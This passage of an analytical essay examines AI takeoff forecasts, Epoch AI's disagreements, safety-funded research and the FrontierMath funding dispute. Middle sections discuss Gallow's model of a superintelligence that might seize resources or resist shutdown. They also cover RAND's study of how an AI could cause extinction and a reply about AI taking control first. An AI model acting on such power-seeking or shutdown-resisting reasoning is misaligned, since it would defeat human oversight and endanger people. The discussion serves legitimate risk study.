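- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, for example how many hours of human-quality research a fixed number of computer operations can produce.
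- *E* is research effort.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- β measures how much harder new improvements become as *A* rises.
- λ measures how much a larger effort speeds up research at a given moment. It is less than 1 if extra researchers partly repeat one another's work.

Once AI systems do all the research, better software also supplies more researchers. Effort is then *E* = *c* × *A*, where *c* is the computing power that runs them. Putting this into the equation gives

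growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, each improvement takes longer than the one before. Epoch AI's staff usually state the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β.

Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.5, and *A* takes 12 months to double for the first time. The next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. In the equation, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, but any real system would hit some limit first. If β is 1.5 instead, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes 24.

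The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improve in public. Its developers test every proposed change, so the number of tests measures their effort. Researchers can convert the gain in playing strength into an equivalent amount of extra computing time. The estimate of *r* is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a value above it.

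The median estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. But each is based on a single average growth rate, and some measure how efficiently the software is trained, while the equation requires how efficiently it runs. Epoch AI concluded that returns above 1 were very plausible but that the data were not strong evidence for a software-only explosion. The estimates for the US economy are only 0.25 to 0.32. The explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe is still possible at these values because people would be building more machines as well as finding ideas.

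### What a shortage of computing power would do

The equation models research as thought alone. But AI researchers also have to train models to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same chips. Erdil and Barnett noted that software efficiency and computing power for experiments had both been growing about three- to fourfold a year, and suspected that the software gains depended on the hardware.

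Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

E = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*E* is again research effort. *L* is research labor, whether human or AI, and *K* is the computing power available for experiments, both scaled so that today's amount is 1. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labor. As before, a more negative ρ means that the scarcer input holds back the other more. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is a more familiar measure of the same thing.

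With equal weights and ρ = −1, the function becomes

E = 2 / (1/L + 1/K).

Today *L* and *K* are both 1, so *E* is 1. If AI supplies ten times as much labor and computing power stays the same, *E* rises to 1.82. With a hundred times as much labor it is 1.98, and with unlimited labor it is 2, so adding automated researchers alone could at most double research output.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ:

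| Elasticity of substitution σ | ρ | E with 10 times the labor | E with 100 times the labor | E with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in American factories, and concluded that a software-only explosion would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Progress would continue after *E* reached its ceiling, but in Jones's equation the growth rate would then fall as *A*^(−β), so each further doubling would take longer.

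Removing the ceiling isn't enough to produce an explosion. In the bottom row of the table, labor contributes only the fraction *a* of any proportional increase in effort. The growth rate of *A* then varies as *A*^(*a*λ − β), and progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1/*a*. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assigned about two thirds of the weight to computing power and one third to labor, which would require *r* to exceed 3. They estimated *r* by dividing the growth of AI software efficiency by the growth of research inputs, using natural logarithms of the yearly increases:

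r ≈ 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The 1.1 is a tripling of software efficiency each year, the 1.3 is for computing power, and the 0.85 is for labor. By this estimate, AI research is far below the threshold of 3. The researchers also warned that the data are weak and proposed experiments to replace them, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power.

Another of Erdil's reasons for doubt was that many of the best software innovations seem to work only in very large models. Suppose that an AI's capability is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of its software and *T* is the computing power used to train it. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the developer gets more chips.

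He admitted that none of these arguments was very strong. He gave a 10 percent chance that, for at least a few months in the following decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster than usual while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubled. Algorithms usually improve threefold each year, so three months at ten times that pace would equal two and a half years of normal progress. Anyone who thinks such rapid progress could end in catastrophe would still find a 10 percent chance worrying.

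### How defenders of an explosion reply

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the opposing case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that soon after AI can do AI research, its developers could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Software can also improve without new factories. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. Training resources, adjusted for better algorithms, have recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

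Erdil and Barnett's ceiling concerns speed, so pointing to an enormous limit doesn't rebut their argument. But defenders can object to the factory estimate. Nobody has a good measurement of σ for AI research, and if it were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the ceiling would rise from 5 to 512. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

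A more serious objection is that better software might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a team can train the same test model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Labor and usable computing power then grow together. Because research effort doubles whenever both double, whatever the value of ρ, the bottleneck disappears. Epoch AI had already recognized that its case depended on this. The objection fails if researchers must test their ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones, because those tests get bigger as the field advances. Whether those tests matter more than tests of a fixed size is probably the most important open question in the dispute, and outsiders can't settle it with the data AI companies publish.

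There are other possible explanations for why software and hardware advanced together. Companies with growing budgets hired more researchers as they bought more chips, so the extra researchers may explain much of the software progress. Researchers may also have found improvements that work only in huge models because their employers wanted to build huge models. A company short of chips would look for different improvements.

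The production function also treats one brilliant AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. An AI that chose its experiments better might learn as much from one experiment as people do from twenty. Erdil and Barnett could answer that computers have automated parts of research for decades, including much of the programming, without any explosion. This history is fair evidence about tools that help researchers, but weaker evidence about machines that replace them.

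### The evidence of 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate how strong the feedback loop already is. The lead author works at METR, which supported the paper financially, and one of the nine authors is partly based at Epoch AI. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate by itself if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. That requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

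return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate of *r*. Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1 because efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale. They estimate that the index rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, or about 15 points for a tenfold gain. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, progress accelerates by itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

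Their rough estimate is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Early in that period, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering, and one influential study found that it slowed programmers down. Later, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

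Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The figure also comes from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't match the 16 points exactly. But an average over the whole period may hide a recent rise. The group expects the effect to keep growing and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The paper lists a newer estimate, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year when all stages of training are counted. If that replaced the tripling and nothing else changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research inputs may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. The calculation helps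 identify what to measure, but it is too uncertain to show that an explosion is far off.

AI companies' own figures mostly point toward a stronger loop:

- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that runs AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.
- Anthropic reported that each of its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
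- When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Models released in 2025 had managed 50 percent.

OpenAI didn't give the share, which could still be small after a hundredfold increase if it started out tiny. Counting lines of code rewards long programs. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, smaller than those reported by Anthropic's staff. Still, AI companies are clearly using much more AI in their research than a year earlier.

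This is awkward for Erdil and Barnett, who expected AI to affect ordinary jobs well before it could take over research. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. So far AI seems to be changing AI research faster than the rest of the economy. However, their prediction was about fully automated research, which no company has reported.

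Epoch AI's index looks more like steady progress than an explosion. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. In September 2026, it put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. A self-sustaining acceleration should eventually increase that pace, and it hadn't. But weak and strong feedback loops can produce similar scores for some time, especially while companies are also adding chips and staff.

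Erdil's forecast that revenue growth would slow has not done well so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI data showing that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown even faster. A year and a half is a short test of a 20-year forecast, but it is long enough to show that revenue can grow quickly before AI has transformed the economy. A company whose models improve can earn more, buy more chips and improve its models again. Erdil expected this feedback from revenue to computing power to happen mostly later, across the whole economy.

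Progress could still plausibly stay gradual. American developers canceled at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. AI may also accelerate only at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, while judgment and practical skills improve slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would differ from both a secret machine that suddenly outdoes people at everything and the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett described.

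### Disagreement inside Epoch AI

Erdil and his colleague Barnett agreed that takeoff would be gradual but disagreed by decades about when it would start. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast episode that Epoch AI released in March 2025, they debated when the US economy would first grow by more than 5 percent in a year. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median was around 2055 to 2060, while Barnett expected such growth within 10 to 15 years.

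Erdil had also shortened his own forecast. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier written discussion, he gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs, while Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy said 13 years and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four. By April 2025 Erdil's answer to a nearly identical question was about 20 years, and he wrote that many others at Epoch AI expected much less. The description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, goes further than the 10 percent he gave in writing, presenting both men as finding an intelligence explosion implausible, though convinced that the economy would one day double every year or two.

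Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes a more neutral position. It predicts that computing power, investment and the other main inputs to AI will probably keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists tighter regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of a substantial part of AI research among the most credible reasons these trends might not hold. A reader who expects a software-only explosion could accept nearly all of these claims.

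Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, wrote in April 2025 that he had helped start the organization to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had become more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more. He stressed that not all his staff share his opinions, and said that a range of views helps Epoch AI work out what will happen. He also pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very fast and dangerous AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch AI's work, although he disagrees with both.

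Sevilla was not very worried that AI would seize power by force, but he did worry that a few people would gain too much power, and that humans would gradually lose their influence as AI took over their roles. A permanent loss of human influence would be an AI catastrophe, and the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett predict could cause it without a sudden takeoff. Sevilla still supported faster AI development on balance, so that people could enjoy the benefits sooner.

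He said all this in public while Epoch AI depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its donations, which makes it unlikely that the funder dictated conclusions or that he censored himself. His change of mind also shows that donors can't reliably control research by choosing founders who share their concerns, because a founder may lose some of those concerns while doing the funded work.

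## Other funded papers and trials that lowered the estimated danger

AI Impacts and Epoch AI could be exceptions among safety-funded organizations. Philosophers, a defense think tank and two randomized trials have also produced reassuring results, but few of these have a firm link to safety-motivated funding. Public records show that Open Philanthropy funded a philosophy paper on whether AI systems would seek power. A biology trial in which language models gave beginners little measurable help lists its sponsors, whose motives were mixed. The link is weaker for the other works, because knowing where an author works doesn't establish who paid for a particular paper.

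### Would an AI with random goals seek power?

In February 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, received $1,433,000 to support a fellowship for philosophers, along with a workshop and competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). Open Philanthropy recommended the grant and listed it under potential risks from advanced AI. That June one of the fellows, J. Dmitri Gallow of the Australian Catholic University, posted *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), a draft he wrote as part of the fellowship. The center included it in a public list of the fellows' work, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*.

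The draft became Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 claim that a superintelligent machine, whatever its goal, would probably do better by surviving, keeping that goal, improving its mind and its technology, and gathering resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. If it holds, even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could have a reason to get rid of people. The second step of Grace's basic argument relies on the same idea.

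Like Grace, Gallow objects that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. An AI that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to hoard resources.

To find out how strongly rationality favors such means, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia. He grants Bostrom that her desires are a random draw from everything an agent could want. A number *D*(*W*) measures how well each possible world *W* would satisfy her. On average every world scores the same, a score is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount, and her liking for one world reveals nothing about her liking for another. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

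EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

Here *P_A*(*W*) is the probability of world *W* if she does *A*. Comparing two acts gives

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × D(W).

The differences in brackets add up to zero because each act's probabilities add up to 1. The average score therefore cancels out, and a positive result is as likely as a negative one. If Sia's only options were to seize everyone's resources or leave them alone, she would be equally likely to do either. A 50% chance of seizure is still worrying, but it contradicts the claim that random goals would make her more likely than not to seize them.

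With three or more options the odds can be uneven. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of *A* has a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²).

The square root is 1 when an act is certain to lead to one world, and 0.5 when it could lead to any of four equally likely worlds. An act with a larger square root has a wider spread, so it is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. Suppose one act has a certain result, two others each have four equally likely results, and all nine results are different. Sia then picks the certain act about 40 percent of the time and each of the others about 30 percent.

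So Sia leans toward acts that leave less to chance, but these aren't necessarily the ones Bostrom feared. Gallow points out that Sia can't foresee what she would choose after improving her own mind. If she is a new and disruptive kind of agent, her survival may also leave more to chance than her destruction would.

He finds two more biases in decisions with several stages. Sia tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected, and she tends to prefer options that give her more choices later. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another lets her choose between two. If her preferences among the three outcomes are random, her favorite is behind the second door two times out of three. Gallow says that having more choices isn't the same as having power or staying alive, though they may coincide in a particular decision. He concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" the view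 that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

This result is less reassuring than it may seem. Gallow also proves that Sia has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of choosing any given option in a one-off decision with *n* options. With three options, that is 25 percent. If one of the three were to disempower humanity, and ten agents with independently random desires each faced the choice, the chance that at least one would do it would be at least 94 percent. The guaranteed minimum for a single agent falls to about 0.1 percent with eleven options, so it depends heavily on how Sia's possible actions are divided into options, and no theorem determines the right division.

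The preference for later choices could also matter more than "weakly" suggests. If staying on let Sia choose among 99 outcomes and shutting down led to only one, then by the same reasoning as with the two doors, she would resist shutdown 99 times out of 100. Her preference for certainty could bring the odds back toward even if shutting down left much less to chance. Gallow has shown that the general argument is weaker than Bostrom made it sound, but how much danger remains depends on the situations real systems face. Gallow calls for less speculation and more empirical work.

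His result also depends on the assumption that desires are random, which he accepts for the sake of argument. Developers train their systems to do particular things, which could make a system either safer or more dangerous than Sia. Jenner and Treutlein's version of the argument, in which people give machines very hard objectives, doesn't depend on random goals.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss Gallow's result in the journal *Philosophy of AI* and are mostly sympathetic to it. They add that an AI might want power but not enough to exterminate anyone, much as a state can seek power and still place some value on the welfare of foreigners. They say the exact strength of the convergence arguments is still being investigated. Their assessment is not fully independent, because Gallow thanks Goldstein for feedback and the fellowship's list also includes Goldstein's work.

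The funding record is good evidence that the center did not dictate Gallow's conclusions. The center knew what he was working on, since it wrote on its page *Dmitri Gallow* that he was using decision theory to investigate instrumental convergence, and it publicized a draft that challenged one of the main arguments for worrying about AI catastrophe. The record is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerates skeptical conclusions, because Open Philanthropy funded a fellowship and not this paper.

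### Two works with a less certain link to donors

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, David Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks the idea rests on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because research has diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so a machine that has just made itself smarter also faces harder problems, and its progress may still slow down.

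Thorstad argues that people who predict runaway growth bear the burden of proof, but his argument can't establish how quickly the returns to research diminish. Eth and Davidson could accept diminishing returns and still expect the extra machine researchers to outweigh them. Epoch AI's staff tried to answer this question with equations and data from chess programs.

The institute seems to have welcomed the disagreement. It says in its research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, that it is "just as interested" in careful work arguing against these risks as in work arguing for them, and it published Harris's (2024) plain-language summary of Thorstad's paper. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety that he came to the field because "it was mostly a job", a postdoctoral position that included work on the long-term future. He doesn't describe himself as a believer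 who later had doubts. All this is evidence that his employer was open-minded, but it doesn't show that a safety-motivated donor paid for the paper.

The same is true of a 2025 report from RAND, a think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that he proposed the project himself. His team asked how difficult it would be for an AI to kill everyone through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate changes to the climate. They didn't try to estimate the probability of extinction.

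The RAND team judged that even a nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everybody. People are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, so a weapon can kill a horrifying number of them and still leave survivors. But the team could not rule out extinction from a pandemic, and it called the climate scenario a "true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

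Vermeer also thinks that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the necessary physical systems, either persuade people to help or hide its actions from them, and keep running after everyone was gone, as ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports. He considers this extremely difficult but not impossible, and he opposes shutting down AI research over that possibility.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, replied the following month with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that controlling a population doesn't require killing all of it. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The reply argues that an AI that had taken control this way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

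The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy, because a large army had already invaded the country, and an AI would have to get an equivalent force from somewhere. But the objection does identify a real gap, since RAND looked for ways to kill everyone directly, whereas many people who fear AI expect humans to lose control first. One reader of the reply fairly defended RAND by pointing out that it had deliberately chosen a narrow question. RAND's findings lower the estimated danger of sudden extermination by the three methods it studied, but they are little help in estimating other dangers.

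Another objection in the reply is that RAND tried to guess the plans of something much smarter than its researchers. There is no obvious way around this, since examining three methods can't rule out a fourth. But rejecting every analysis for that reason makes the fear impossible to test.

### A trial with beginners in a biology laboratory

Researchers can more directly test the fear that language models might help people with little training make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomized trial of this kind so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They thank three funders: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a general philanthropy; and Sentinel Bio, which advises donors on preventing pandemics. Sentinel Bio recommended,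 for example, a donation of about $1.1 million to a Johns Hopkins center for that purpose, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*.

Of the three funders, Sentinel Bio comes closest to being motivated by safety, although its main concern is disease rather than AI. The Forum's members may worry about misuse, but they also sell the models and would benefit from a reassuring result. So the trial's result didn't clearly go against its funders' interests.

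Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks, using harmless materials. The preregistered primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

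| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Nearly everyone failed, and the language models made no detectable difference. With so few successes, chance had a large influence on the result, and two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

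The forecasters had expected the models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside that interval. They overestimated how many people would finish, but the primary result doesn't show that they overestimated how much the models would help. The team calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

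The other results slightly favored the language-model group. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when all participants were included. On cell culture, the task with the clearest difference, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. Participants with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

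The team then pooled the evidence in a statistical analysis it had not planned in advance. The result suggested that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval, 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues call the help modest, which seems right. The pooled estimate makes a very large benefit for beginners unlikely but leaves a moderate one quite plausible.

Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and the tasks left out much of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The participants' inexperience may also have kept them from recognizing bad advice. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models, more practiced users or better software could change it. The trial should reduce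 confidence that chatbots were already turning novices into competent virologists in 2025, but it is much less reassuring about the models of 2027.

### What fixing the outcome in advance changes

Hong and colleagues named their main measurement before the participants began, so they would have had to report four successes out of 77 and five out of 76 whatever they thought of the dangers of AI. Essayists have more freedom, because they can look at all the evidence before deciding which parts matter. If a funder prefers worried essayists, those writers' judgment affects every page, even when they are completely honest.

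A skeptical result from such a trial is therefore unusually hard to attribute to a funder choosing authors for their opinions. The planning assumption suggests that this team expected the models to help a great deal, but the result was flat. However, the trial is weaker evidence than an essay of how a funder treats dissenters, because nobody had to hold an unpopular opinion to produce it.

After registering the study, the team replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. Once the sessions had ended, it also lowered the pass mark on one task to a fifth of the original level, because the supplies provided had made the first target unrealistic. Changes like these could bias the results toward a favored conclusion if the researchers knew who was in which group. The people assessing and analyzing the results did not know this, so they couldn't tell which group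 a lower pass mark would help.

Blinding does not protect a trial from a badly chosen question. Even if the companies that sold the heart drugs had registered every trial in advance, counting irregular heartbeats instead of deaths would have led them to report, honestly but disastrously, that the drugs worked. The biology trial tested beginners rather than trained biologists, on separate tasks rather than a complete project, over eight weeks rather than a year, and each of these choices could change the result without anyone altering the data.

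Hong and colleagues made their trial more likely to reveal a danger by switching off the models' safety filters and giving participants new models as the companies released them. But the sample was too small for the success rates that occurred, so the trial was more likely to miss a real effect. A sponsor that wanted reassurance could get it without dishonesty by paying for several small trials. I see no sign that this happened here, since the team had planned for a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect it expected.

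The results of a METR trial depended just as much on the choice of task and model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) studied 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they already knew well. They took longer on average when they could use AI. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), the researchers attributed this partly to the time spent reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions. METR looks for dangerous abilities in AI, but this result is reassuring to anyone who fears that AI will soon speed up AI research. As with RAND, knowing who employed the researchers doesn't alone establish who paid for the study.

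The trial included only sixteen programmers, all working on familiar code, so it is a poor guide to programmers in general, and its tools date from early 2025. The gains that technical workers reported in METR's later survey don't disprove the slowdown, because the survey measured opinions about newer tools and the trial measured how long work took with older ones. Other data suggest both could be partly right. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes records from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individuals kept their gains from AI, but review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains. A company could therefore benefit much less than its programmers report, even if they do work faster.

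Funders can also influence which results are published. Suppose they pay for ten separate trials of a model that gives no help, and each trial has a 5 percent chance of finding a benefit by accident. The chance that at least one trial finds a benefit is about 40 percent, and if only that trial is published, readers will see a danger that doesn't exist. Registration makes selective publication easier to catch, because outsiders can look for trials that began but had no published results.

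Hong and colleagues disclose an arrangement that could have given funders some say over publication. An advisory board reviewed the ethical risks of publishing and authorized the paper. Two of its ten members represented the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. The researchers say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. There are good reasons to have experts check a biology paper for dangerous details before release, and the board did approve an inconvenient result. It would still be better if the people who approve such a paper had no connection to its funders.

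## Industry money: the OpenAI benchmark contract and the founding of Mechanize

AI companies and technology investors also pay researchers who study where AI is heading. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI's best-known mathematics test, and a contract kept OpenAI's role secret for a time. Three months after details of the arrangement became public, three Epoch AI researchers founded Mechanize. Google later discussed paying more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology.

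Coefficient Giving accounts for 95 percent of Epoch AI's listed donations, but that figure excludes payments from clients. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* names the larger clients, including Anthropic and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, but gives no amounts. A commenter on the grant-making site Manifund quoted Epoch AI as saying that Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 75 percent of its funding and that the rest came from other donors and service agreements. The commenter complained that the statement didn't mention OpenAI. If the figure is right, clients supplied at most about a quarter of Epoch AI's funding at that time.

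### A mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so that a model could not repeat an answer it had already seen instead of working it out. Leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. A month later, OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, and reported a score of just over 25 percent (Meyer 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*).

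Few people knew that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December. It then updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

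That became public in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said the contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing it earlier. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to look closer to human-level AI than it was.

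According to Epoch AI's later account, the contract never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it did not tell many of them. OpenAI's secrecy therefore explains only why the mathematicians weren't told the company's name. Those who didn't know a company was involved had no chance to decide whether to help an AI developer measure its progress, and some might have refused.

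### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, and Epoch AI was still finishing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer objected that a proper test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection was reasonable, since a company that knows the questions can hire mathematicians to answer them or train its model on similar ones. He also called the messaging "muddled" because one Epoch AI official had suggested that the withheld set already existed, while another said the team was still working on it.

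The later arrangement partly met his objection. Epoch AI added a harder group of problems, Tier 4, and kept both the questions and the solutions of 20 of them from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists exactly what OpenAI could see and compares the scores of one of its models, GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
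| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| Score on the other problems | 42% | 55% |

A model that had learned the answers should score higher on problems whose answers OpenAI has. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on those problems in the easier tiers but 30 points lower in Tier 4, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, also showed no sign of cheating in Tier 4. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight problems it solved at least once were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

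These comparisons make large-scale memorization unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest advantage. With only 53 withheld solutions in the easier tiers, the 95 percent interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −5 to +25 points. The withheld problems may also happen to be easier or harder than the rest. A better test would check whether the gap is larger for OpenAI's models than for those of its competitors, which had no access to any of the problems.

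OpenAI could also benefit without training on any of the problems, by testing several versions of a model and reporting the best score. Suppose it tested ten versions that would each solve 25 percent of such problems in the long run. On 300 problems, luck typically moves a score by about 2.5 points, so the best of the ten would score nearly 29 percent on average, if their luck were independent. This gain is small compared with a jump from 2 to 25 percent. The bigger advantage was that OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could measure its progress privately whenever it liked. Anyone who thinks faster AI development is dangerous has reason to object to that, even if every published score was honest.

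### What Epoch AI did differently afterwards

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Its results pages now include this information. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, for example, discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The same page reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors affecting 42 percent of the problems.

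Epoch AI also changed the business arrangement for a new set of *FrontierMath* problems, which professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, paid for the pilot. Companies can buy access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI promises to offer that access uniformly and give no company exclusive access. OpenAI has since become one of the customers.

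FrontierMath received both safety-motivated money and industry money. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 to improve the benchmark. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, had paid for an early pilot of it and later invested in Mechanize.

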